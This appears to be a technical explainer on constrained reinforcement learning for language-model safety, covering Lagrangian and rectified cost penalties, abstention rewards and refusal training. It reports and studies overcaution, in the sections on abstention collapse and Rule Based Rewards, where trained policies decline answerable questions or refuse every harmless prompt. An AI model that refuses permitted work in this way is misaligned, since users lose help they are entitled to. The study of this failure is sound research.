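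If λ = 1, α = 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, the logarithm of λ rises by 0.08, so λ becomes about 1.08. If the average is instead 2 below the limit, λ falls to about 0.92. The step also scales with λ, so a low multiplier recovers slowly. If the average stays 2 above the limit, λ needs more than 100 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, but only seven more to pass 2. A policy that has complied for a long time can therefore become harmful again well before the penalty is large enough to correct it.

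The division by 1 + λ also limits how strongly the penalty can act. Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty between the reward and the cost, and after the division the policy maximises

$$\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Raising λ shifts weight from reward to cost, but the weight on cost never exceeds 1. With the paper's β of 0.1, one extra unit of cost multiplies a response's probability under the optimal policy by exp(−10) when λ = 1, and by no less than exp(−20) however high λ goes. GRPO's normalisation would weaken this feedback further.

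Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and ran three rounds of training. In each round they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and updated the policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that made it fail. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

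On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness (Elo ratings turn pairwise wins into a scale). These results reflect the whole procedure, including the new data, the attack prompts and the stricter limit, so they don't show how much the adaptive multiplier contributed.

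Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 judging the results against Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

This is surprising, because in theory the right fixed weight should do as well as an adaptive one. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) analyse the constrained problem with a KL penalty. If at least one policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, the optimal policy is the same one that a fixed penalty weight, λ*, would produce. An adaptive multiplier is a way to find that weight. The advantage Dai and colleagues measured must therefore come from the path of training,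 gaps between the weights they tested, or other differences between the runs.

### How safe prompts offset harmful ones

Average harm can stay within its limit while many individual responses exceed it. Suppose a policy answers 100 prompts, and 90 responses have a harm score of −1 while 10 have a score of +5. The average is (−90 + 50)/100 = −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0, although a tenth of the responses are harmful. The multiplier then falls, which reduces the penalty for further harm.

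The share of harmful responses can be much larger. If harmless responses have a cost of −5 and harmful ones +1, the average stays at or below zero as long as no more than five sixths of the responses are harmful. A stricter limit can still allow such offsets. With a limit of −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, 90 responses at −4 and 10 at +5 comply, with an average of −3.1.

The policy can therefore meet the limit by making harmless answers score as even safer. Lowering the cost of the 90 safe responses from −1 to −2 would reduce the average by 0.9 without preventing any harm. A more cautious answer to one user's harmless question does not offset a dangerous answer to another user.

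The single multiplier λ* also affects where the remaining harm occurs. Ignoring the KL penalty, the optimal policy favours a harmful answer over a harmless one wherever the extra reward exceeds λ* times the extra cost, and λ* is the same for every prompt. Harm therefore concentrates on the prompts where it improves the helpfulness score most, which may well be those where a detailed answer is most dangerous.

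Replacing each negative cost with zero before averaging removes these offsets. In the first example, the average positive part is (90 × 0 + 10 × 5)/100 = 0.5. Making safe responses safer no longer lowers this number, so the policy has to reduce the harmful costs. The order matters, because averaging first and then removing the negative part gives zero in this example.

### A penalty that starts past the limit

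Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, average first. Their method, CS-RLHF, replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed weight λ and maximises

$$J_R-\lambda\,\max(J_C,0)$$

where J<sub>R</sub> is the average reward and J<sub>C</sub> is the average cost minus the limit. This objective behaves differently from an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight. Suppose a harmful answer earns 2 more reward than a harmless one and costs 1, while the harmless one costs nothing. The limit on average cost is 0.1, and there is no KL penalty. The optimal policies give harmful answers at these rates:

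| Weight λ | Ordinary penalty | Rectified penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% |
| 300 | 0% | 10% |

A weight of 1 is too small for either penalty. With any weight above 2, the ordinary penalty eliminates harmful answers, while the rectified penalty reduces average harm exactly to the limit. The designer therefore needs only a large enough weight, not a precise one. However, whenever harm earns extra reward, the optimal policy causes as much harm as the limit allows.

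The weight is large enough when it exceeds λ*, the multiplier of the constrained problem. The proof is short. Let π* be the constrained optimum, and include any KL penalty in J<sub>R</sub>. Under the same conditions as before, every policy π satisfies

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda^*J_C(\pi)\le J_R(\pi^*)$$

If π exceeds the limit, J<sub>C</sub>(π) is positive, so replacing λ* with a larger λ lowers the left side further, and π scores below π*. If π stays within the limit, it receives no penalty, and its reward can't exceed that of π*, the best policy within the limit. The maximum of the rectified objective is therefore exactly the constrained optimum.

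*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a constrained problem is equivalent to optimising against the worst multiplier in a bounded set, as long as the set contains an optimal one. With a single limit and multipliers between 0 and Λ, the worst multiplier is Λ when the policy exceeds the limit and 0 when it is below, so the constraint becomes a rectified penalty with weight Λ.

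Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If rewards lie between −R<sub>max</sub> and R<sub>max</sub> and the penalty weight λ is at least R<sub>max</sub>/ε, the penalized optimum earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum and exceeds the limit by at most ε. Their proof assumes that the constrained optimum has a non-negative average reward, which the bound on rewards does not ensure. Without this assumption, the same argument requires λ to be at least 2R<sub>max</sub>/ε.

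They used λ = 20. At that weight, their condition keeps the excess below 0.1 only if rewards stay between −2 and 2. The exact condition, λ > λ*, may explain why a moderate weight works in practice. λ* is the extra reward the policy could gain per unit of additional allowed cost. If raising the limit by 0.01 would add 0.05 to the average reward, λ* is about 5, so a weight of 20 is more than enough. But the designer does not know λ* in advance, and an adaptive multiplier works by estimating it.

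### The case against adaptive multipliers

Pandit and colleagues object that an adaptive multiplier needs tuning, can make training unstable, and gives guarantees that hold only on average over the course of training. The last objection has some force because standard proofs for methods that alternate between updating the policy and updating the multiplier often apply to an average of all the policies produced during training, whereas developers deploy a single set of parameters. During training, the policy can swing between too much harm and too much caution.

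Their claim that someone must tune the multiplier λ for each prompt does not apply to Safe RLHF, which uses one value for all prompts. Finding that value need not be difficult either, because the optimal policy's average cost never rises as λ increases, as Chittepu and colleagues show. A binary search can therefore find the right λ using responses from a frozen model. Chittepu and colleagues use this method to select among a model's responses without further training.

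The comparison of guarantees is also uneven. The theorem for CS-RLHF describes the exact maximum of its objective, which PPO may never reach. The exact optimum of the Lagrangian method, with the right multiplier, also meets the limit. The practical question is which method comes closer in a finite run.

To address this, Pandit and colleagues compared policies trained with different objectives and cost models. Their cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels, without rankings. They tested the policies on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a benchmark of requests designed to elicit harmful answers. Both people and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, judged the responses.

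| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, human judges | Safe and helpful, human judges | Safe, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The rectified penalty raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 with the new one. The smaller gain is about twice its standard error for samples of this size. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful also rose, so the improvement did not come only from more refusals. In a separate comparison on 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win.

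The table does not show that a rectified penalty is better at any given weight. In another experiment, Pandit and colleagues compared a weight that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. The varying weight left many responses to jailbreak prompts above the cost threshold. The fixed weight brought every response below the threshold but made many of them much less helpful. Since the fixed weight was at least three times larger, the higher weight alone could explain the result.

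On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model marked 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe and had an overall accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies between 85% and 96% for their cost models. A different version of the model or a different cut-off might explain the gap, but if the Safe RLHF baseline was set up badly, CS-RLHF's advantage would look larger than it is. The benchmark may also favour the new cost model, whose data includes 200 prompts written in the style of JailbreakBench.

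Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to the rankings. In their example, a safe response ranks as more harmful than an even safer one with a cost of −0.9. They argue that many such comparisons outweigh the few labels and push the safe response's cost above zero. But the loss that Dai and colleagues give includes the labels of both responses in every comparison, so adding comparisons also gives the labels more weight. With equal weights on labels and rankings, the loss is lowest when the safe response's cost is −0.45, which is still safe.

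### What an average penalty does to a single response

Like Safe RLHF, CS-RLHF lets safe responses to some prompts offset harmful responses to others. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety on average, not for each sample. In the earlier example, the average of −0.4 is below the limit of 0, so the penalty is zero despite the ten harmful responses. An adaptive multiplier would still be positive at that point, although falling.

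The training code applies the rule to each batch. If the batch's average cost exceeds the limit, the code gives the cost advantages their full weight λ; otherwise it ignores them. Costs in CS-RLHF lie between 0 and 1. Pandit and colleagues list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, which probably follow Safe RLHF's sign convention and mean limits of 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose a batch of four contains one response at 0.9 and three at 0.05. The average is about 0.26, below both limits, so the clearly harmful response isn't penalized, and if it is helpful, PPO makes it more likely.

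The same response would get the full penalty in a worse batch, because the penalty depends on the other responses in the batch, much as a response's advantage in GRPO depends on its group. Near the limit, the penalty switches on and off from batch to batch. If the constrained problem requires a multiplier of 5 and the fixed weight is 20, the penalty needs to be active in roughly a quarter of the batches to have the same average effect. The switching therefore has much the same effect as an adaptive multiplier, but with more noise.

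Pandit and colleagues defend limiting average harm by arguing that a limit on every response would mean optimising against the worst possible one, which they call brittle. An option in between is to penalise the positive part of each response's cost and then average the penalties.

### Limits that do not average harm away

Pandit and colleagues use this option to select among finished responses. They sample ten responses to a prompt and pick the one with the highest R − λ max(C − limit, 0). Here, a safe response to one prompt can't offset a harmful response to another. If at least one of the ten is safe according to the cost model, a large enough λ ensures that the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of CS-RLHF's chosen responses safe, compared with 49 of Safe RLHF's. Both systems used the same kind of selection, so the difference comes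 from their policies and cost models.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) applies this idea during training by penalising violations separately for each prompt. In the example with 100 prompts, this penalty acts on the ten harmful responses and ignores the other 90. But if the method first averages several responses to the same prompt, safe responses can still offset harmful ones within that prompt. Applying the penalty to each response separately prevents this.

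Rectifying each cost, so that negative costs count as zero, makes a limit of zero on the average unreachable, because the average can never be negative and no finite penalty brings it to exactly zero. An adaptive multiplier with that limit could only rise. The designer has to allow a small positive average, such as 0.05, or use a fixed weight and accept whatever rate of harm results. The measure also treats ten responses at +5 and fifty at +1 as equally bad, since both give an average of 0.5 over 100 prompts. A designer who cares mainly about the number of violations would do better to limit the share of responses with a positive cost.

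The measured average may also be wrong because it comes from a finite sample. HC-RLHF, a 2025 method from Chittepu and colleagues, replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee. It builds on the Seldonian framework, in which an algorithm returns a new model only if a statistical test supports the claim that the model is safe, and otherwise reports that it found none.

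Such a test protects against luck in sampling, but whether it stops safe responses from offsetting harmful ones depends on which quantity is tested. In the example, the costs have a standard deviation of 1.8. With 100 test prompts, the upper 95% confidence bound on the average is about −0.10, so the policy passes a limit of 0 despite its ten harmful responses. With 50 prompts and the same proportions, the bound is about +0.02, and the policy fails only because the sample is smaller. Testing the share of violations would be more informative. If a policy has no violations on 300 independently drawn prompts, we can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below 1%, provided the cost model recognises violations correctly.

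RAD, a 2026 method that Chittepu and colleagues also describe, compares whole distributions of cost. It requires the new policy's cost distribution to dominate a comparison distribution. In its simplest form, dominance means that the new policy's costs exceed any given level no more often than the comparison's do. RAD uses optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another.

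Suppose the comparison policy gives 95 responses at a cost of 0 and five at +5. Its average cost is 0.25, so the policy in the example looks better at −0.4. But that policy exceeds a cost of 4 in 10% of cases, compared with 5% for the comparison policy, so it fails the dominance test. Very safe responses elsewhere cannot make up for the extra harmful ones. But if the comparison policy is harmful half the time, a new policy can be harmful nearly as often and still pass. Testing dominance over all prompts together also allows a new policy to be more harmful on some prompts and less harmful on others, as long as the overall distribution doesn't get worse.

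## How penalties decide when a model declines to answer

A model that declines to answer avoids the penalty for a wrong or harmful answer. If declining scores zero, the ratio of that penalty to the reward for a good answer determines how likely a good answer must be for answering to have a higher expected score than declining.

### The confidence an answer needs

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs P and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected reward is p − (1 − p)P, which is positive only if

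$$p>\frac{P}{1+P}$$

The designer can place this threshold at a chosen confidence t by setting the penalty P to t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, 0.75 requires 3, and 0.9 requires 9. Without a penalty, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why models state plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so tuning a model for high scores rewards guessing. They propose that benchmarks state the confidence threshold t and the matching penalty in each question's instructions. (They list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) Their proposal concerns evaluation, but the same calculation applies to a training reward.

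A designer can get the same threshold without negative rewards by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. These values come from adding P to every reward in the penalty scheme and dividing by 1 + P. GRPO's advantages are identical under both schemes. But with a fixed KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation, the penalty scheme influences the policy more strongly. At t = 0.9 its rewards span 10 instead of 1, which has the same effect as making the KL coefficient β ten times smaller.

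If declining earns some other amount a, the threshold becomes (a + P)/(1 + P). In RLHF, a is the score the reward model gives to "I don't know", and it can differ from prompt to prompt. If the reward model scores a correct answer 2, a wrong answer −1 and a decline −2, the best policy never declines.

Grading errors also change the threshold. Suppose P is 3, but the reward model scores half of all wrong answers as correct, giving them 1 instead of −3. The expected reward of answering is then p − (1 − p), so the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.5. The training experiments below avoid most of this problem because they check answers against known solutions, which RLHF often can't do.

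### Training experiments

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being correct is above 0.5. GRPO compares each response's reward with the mean for a group of responses to the same question, so declining scores above the mean whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. With three correct answers, four wrong ones and one decline, the mean is −0.125 and training makes declining more likely. If there are instead four correct answers and three wrong ones, the mean is +0.125 and training makes declining less likely.

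Wei and colleagues compared this with a binary reward of −1 for anything other than a correct answer. They trained on questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and gave the model retrieved documents. Llama 3.1 8B produced these results on CRAG's test questions:

| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| RLHF baseline | 52.7% | 7.6% | 39.7% |
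| Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The model trained with the binary reward gave the most correct answers but almost never declined. The TruthRL model's rate of correct answers was 3.7 percentage points lower, but it gave half as many wrong answers. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, it declined 84.5% of the time, while the binary-reward model answered nearly all of them wrong.

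Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, which moves the theoretical threshold:

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

These numbers allow a rough check of the theory. When the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, the policy should drop answers with a chance of being right between those values. Correct answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6, so correct answers made up about 63% of the net loss, as predicted. When the threshold rose from 25% to 50%, they made up only 13%. The policy trained with the reward of −0.5 was apparently still answering many questions that it should have declined even at the 25% threshold.

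Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for declining works best. However, they judge the runs by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also gives a decline 0 points. If the evaluation instead gives half a point for declining, the run trained with a reward of +0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward for declining therefore depends on how much a decline is worth to the user.

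In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty, training a separate Qwen3.5-4B policy at each value on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The last two columns show the resulting answers scored under two different penalties.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Average score at penalty 1 | Average score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
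| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Under each penalty, the policy trained with it scored best of the three. The policy trained with a penalty of 10 declined 34% of the problems, which reduced its correct answers by about 26 percentage points and its wrong answers by fewer than nine. About three quarters of the declined answers would have been correct, but at that penalty, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 91%.

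Qwen3-1.7B was also trained on logic puzzles in which each inhabitant of an island either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty for wrong answers, about 15% of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle. Responses that broke the required format or ran too long received half the penalty of a wrong answer, so attempting a puzzle was somewhat riskier than the formula implies.

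### Whether the policy can use its own confidence

The threshold helps only if the policy can distinguish questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. Otherwise a higher penalty can change how often it declines, but can't limit the refusals to questions it would get wrong.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model predicted when it would decline to answer. When the prompt set no confidence threshold for answering, the model answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the prompt set one, the model gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point increase in confidence offset only about a two-thirds-point increase in the threshold.

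Other models respond to a stated penalty even less. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven frontier models from 2025 that a wrong answer would lose between 1 and 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions, even when declining every question would have scored better. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

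Moon then applied the threshold outside the model. After the model had answered, he asked it whether the answer was correct and used labelled examples to calibrate its probability of "yes". He kept only the answers with a calibrated probability above 0.5, which were 46% of the total, and 71% of those were correct. Under the "I abstain" instruction, the same models had answered only 7% of the questions at that threshold, so their decisions did not use all the available information about confidence. The calibration depended on the kind of question, though. When Moon calibrated on one trivia dataset and applied the result to another with a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than declining every question.

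Training on stated thresholds only partly solved this. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples that showed when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of the questions at 0.5, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which was not in its training. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to over 93%. The same training worked better on a Qwen model. Because the training used supervised examples instead of reinforcement learning, the results do not show that a penalty would fail in the same way, but they do suggest that developers should test learned caution under several wordings.

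### How declining becomes a blanket habit

Even a policy with good information about its confidence can learn to decline everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action* how this happens when answering every question would lose score on average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and the policy would be right 70% of the time. Answering everything then earns 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 per question. If the policy treated each question separately, training would suppress only answers with less than 90% confidence. But the questions share parameters, so the many updates against answering also make the policy answer fewer of the questions it knows.

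Recovery is slow because the policy has to answer to learn that answering gets a higher reward than declining. If it answers a question with probability a, the average update to its tendency to answer is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a = 0.01. At a = 0.01, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no answer, so GRPO cannot compare answering with declining in those groups.

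The KL penalty does not prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues show that its pull towards the reference model contains the same factor a(1 − a) as the reward's, so the two fade together. The total penalty is also small. If the reference model answers 88% of the time, a policy that always declines has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At β = 0.05 this subtracts 0.11 per question, far less than the losses the policy avoids in the example. Answering selectively would still score higher than declining everything, so the collapse comes from the training path, not the optimum. The collapse is also easy to miss, because the average reward rises towards zero while the policy stops answering.

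GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the size of a lone penalty. When all the other responses in a group decline to answer, training therefore pushes a wrong answer down only as hard as it would push a correct one up, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%. A penalty of 9, meant to require 90% confidence, would then train the policy to answer questions on which it is only 60% likely to be right.

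Che and colleagues derive these results for a simplified model with a few parameters and note that their theorems do not cover ordinary language models. In their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model stopped answering, within ten training steps, questions that it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model later began to answer again. The logic-puzzle experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues show a similar pattern. At a penalty of 10, the policy declined 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, whereas at a penalty of 20 it never recovered. If it always answered, a policy that is right on 90% of its attempts would still lose 1.1 points per puzzle at a penalty of 20. The same penalty is less dangerous once the policy is more accurate.

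Supervised training can also teach a model to decline questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in repeated attempts. The original Llama model solved 83% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91% of the GSM8K problems. A model trained with TruthRL on the same factual questions declined 2.7%.

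Che and colleagues require an answer and a confidence report for every question during training. The policy earns a reward for correctness plus 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the reported confidence. On average, the second term is highest when c equals the true probability of being correct. The deployed system then withholds answers whose reported confidence is below a threshold, which the developer can change without retraining. Che and colleagues report that this method improved accuracy and calibration and increased the number of questions answered. But on MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues found that, at every penalty above zero, policies trained with a fixed penalty outscored a model trained to state its confidence. Neither approach is clearly better on this evidence.

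### The risk a request can carry

The same calculation applies to requests that might lead to harm. Suppose a safe answer earns 1, a harmful answer costs P and a refusal earns 0. If an answer would be harmful with probability q, answering pays only if

$$q<\frac{1}{1+P}$$

The limit is 10% at P = 9 and 1% at P = 99. If each of 100 requests has a 5% chance that a full answer would be harmful, the best policy at P = 9 answers all of them and causes about five harmful outcomes. At P = 99, it refuses all of them, which prevents those five but also withholds about 95 harmless answers. Whether this counts as over-refusal (refusing requests that a model should answer) depends on whether a harmful answer really is 99 times as bad as a harmless one is good.

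A large penalty can make the policy refuse harmless requests when the cost model raises false alarms. If the cost model wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, answering a harmless request earns 0.95 − 0.05P on average. That is 0.5 at P = 9 but −4 at P = 99, so refusing becomes the better choice unless the policy can learn what triggers the false alarms. A designer who raises the penalty therefore also needs a more accurate cost model.

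A penalty for unnecessary refusals pushes the model toward answering. If the penalty is 1 for refusing a harmless request and 0 for refusing a harmful one, answering has the higher expected reward as long as the probability that the request is harmful is below 2/(2 + P), or about 18% at P = 9.

### Rule Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes over-refusal in an experiment at OpenAI. The researchers first trained a policy with human comparisons of responses to safety-related prompts. It produced no unsafe content but refused every harmless prompt in their test set. The comparisons for harmless prompts contained too few low-ranked refusals for the reward model to learn that an unnecessary refusal was bad.

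Their alternative, Rule Based Rewards, writes the cost of refusing into the reward. A written policy assigns each type of request to one of three responses, which are a brief refusal, a more empathetic refusal for topics such as self-harm, or compliance. A language model acting as grader then estimates the probability that simple statements about a response are true, such as "contains a short apology" or "expresses an inability to comply". The total reward is

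$$R_{\text{tot}}=R_{\text{rm}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where R<sub>rm</sub> is the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness and φ<sub>i</sub> are mostly the grader's probabilities. To fit the weights w<sub>i</sub>, Mu and colleagues generated good and bad responses to each prompt and penalised every pair in which the better response did not lead by at least 1. For a harmless request, the fitted reward should therefore put a refusal well below a helpful answer. The method needed only 518 responses with human labels, which the researchers used to adjust the grader's instructions.

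Mu and colleagues compared three policies trained with PPO, after adding data to correct the first human-feedback run. Members of the team judged the responses for the first two columns, and the automatic grader was used for the last.

| Safety training | Free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Free of unsafe content on risky WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
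| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Rule Based Rewards nearly eliminated the extra refusals but allowed more unsafe content than the human data did. On the risky prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, about 4% of its responses contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for the policy trained on human data. Mu and colleagues prefer their method because it has a higher F1 score, which weights safety and avoiding over-refusal equally. In the human evaluation, it scored 12.3 points better on over-refusal and 2.7 points worse on safety. If a point represents the same number of responses on both measures, the policy trained on human data is better when an unsafe response is more than about 4.5 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal.

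Grader accuracy affected refusals, as expected from the argument about false alarms. Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes, whose average accuracy ranged from 44% to 94%. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests, while safety stayed about the same. Changing the ratio of training prompts that should be refused to prompts that should be answered also shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal.

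### A third option between answering and refusing

A policy that can only answer fully or refuse misses useful responses that carry little risk. Suppose it can also give a harmless partial answer, such as a general explanation without operational details, and that this earns 0.5. With a penalty of P = 9, a full answer earns 1 − 10q on average, so it beats the partial answer only if the risk of harm, q, is below 5%. The policy now gives a partial answer instead of a full one when q is between 5% and 10%, and instead of refusing when q is above 10%.

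OpenAI built this option into GPT-5's training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier safety training relied too much on a prompt's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed instructions when asked a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics, but refused when a more malicious-sounding prompt asked for the same information. Their safe-completion training judges the content of the response instead.

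The training starts with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a high level, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, two reward models score each response, and the reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a borderline, minor one. The helpfulness score h also ranges from 0 to 1. A response can earn it directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering safe alternatives. Some made-up scores show how the reward ranks the options:

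| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, severe violation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Full answer, minor violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

This reward never falls below zero, unlike one with a penalty of 9, so a policy that commits a severe violation loses only the reward that a safe response would have earned. If a full answer earns 1 when it is safe and 0 when it is not, it has a higher expected reward than a partial answer worth 0.5 as long as the risk of a severe violation is below 50%. If the safe alternative earns 0.8, the limit drops to 20%. The credit for indirect help therefore makes the policy more cautious as well as more useful. The risk here is the policy's uncertainty about how the safety model will score the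 response, which should shrink as the policy learns from those scores during training.

As the second row of the table shows, a very helpful answer with a minor violation can get a higher reward than a safe but less helpful one. Grading by severity may therefore encourage small violations while discouraging large ones.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and used a reasoning model to judge the responses. They compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals. The share of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher for GPT-5 on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful for every type of prompt. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in architecture, training data and general ability, so the gains may have other causes.

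A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the method itself. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others, though slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were mostly minor, and the model's violations tended to be less severe overall. A reward that gives partial credit for minor violations would produce this pattern.

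GPT-5's failures were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training left the safety rate on these prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's content policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

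| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |

The gains in helpfulness are weaker evidence of reduced over-refusal than they seem. In the automatic evaluation of the controlled pair, helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on the four-point scale. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one, so it favours the behaviour that the new reward encourages. The improvement was small on harmless prompts, where over-refusal does the most damage.

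## What lowering a response's probability does to the alternatives

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so when training makes a bad response less likely, others must become more likely. Some updates spread the probability over several alternatives. Other updates move nearly all of it to the policy's most likely response and make the remaining responses less likely too, even though they weren't penalised. The outcome depends mainly on how likely the penalised response was before the update.

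### The update for one token

At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit (not the logit function in Llama 2's reward). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here z<sub>v</sub> is the logit of token v and π<sub>v</sub> its probability. When the policy samples a token y, the policy gradient uses the derivative of log π<sub>y</sub>, which is z<sub>y</sub> minus the logarithm of the sum. Differentiating gives

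$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_y}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}1-\pi_y & \text{if } v=y\\[2pt] -\pi_v & \text{if } v\neq y\end{cases}$$

The update multiplies these values by the advantage and a step size, then adds them to the logits. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others. A negative advantage reverses both changes, and each of the other logits rises in proportion to its token's current probability.

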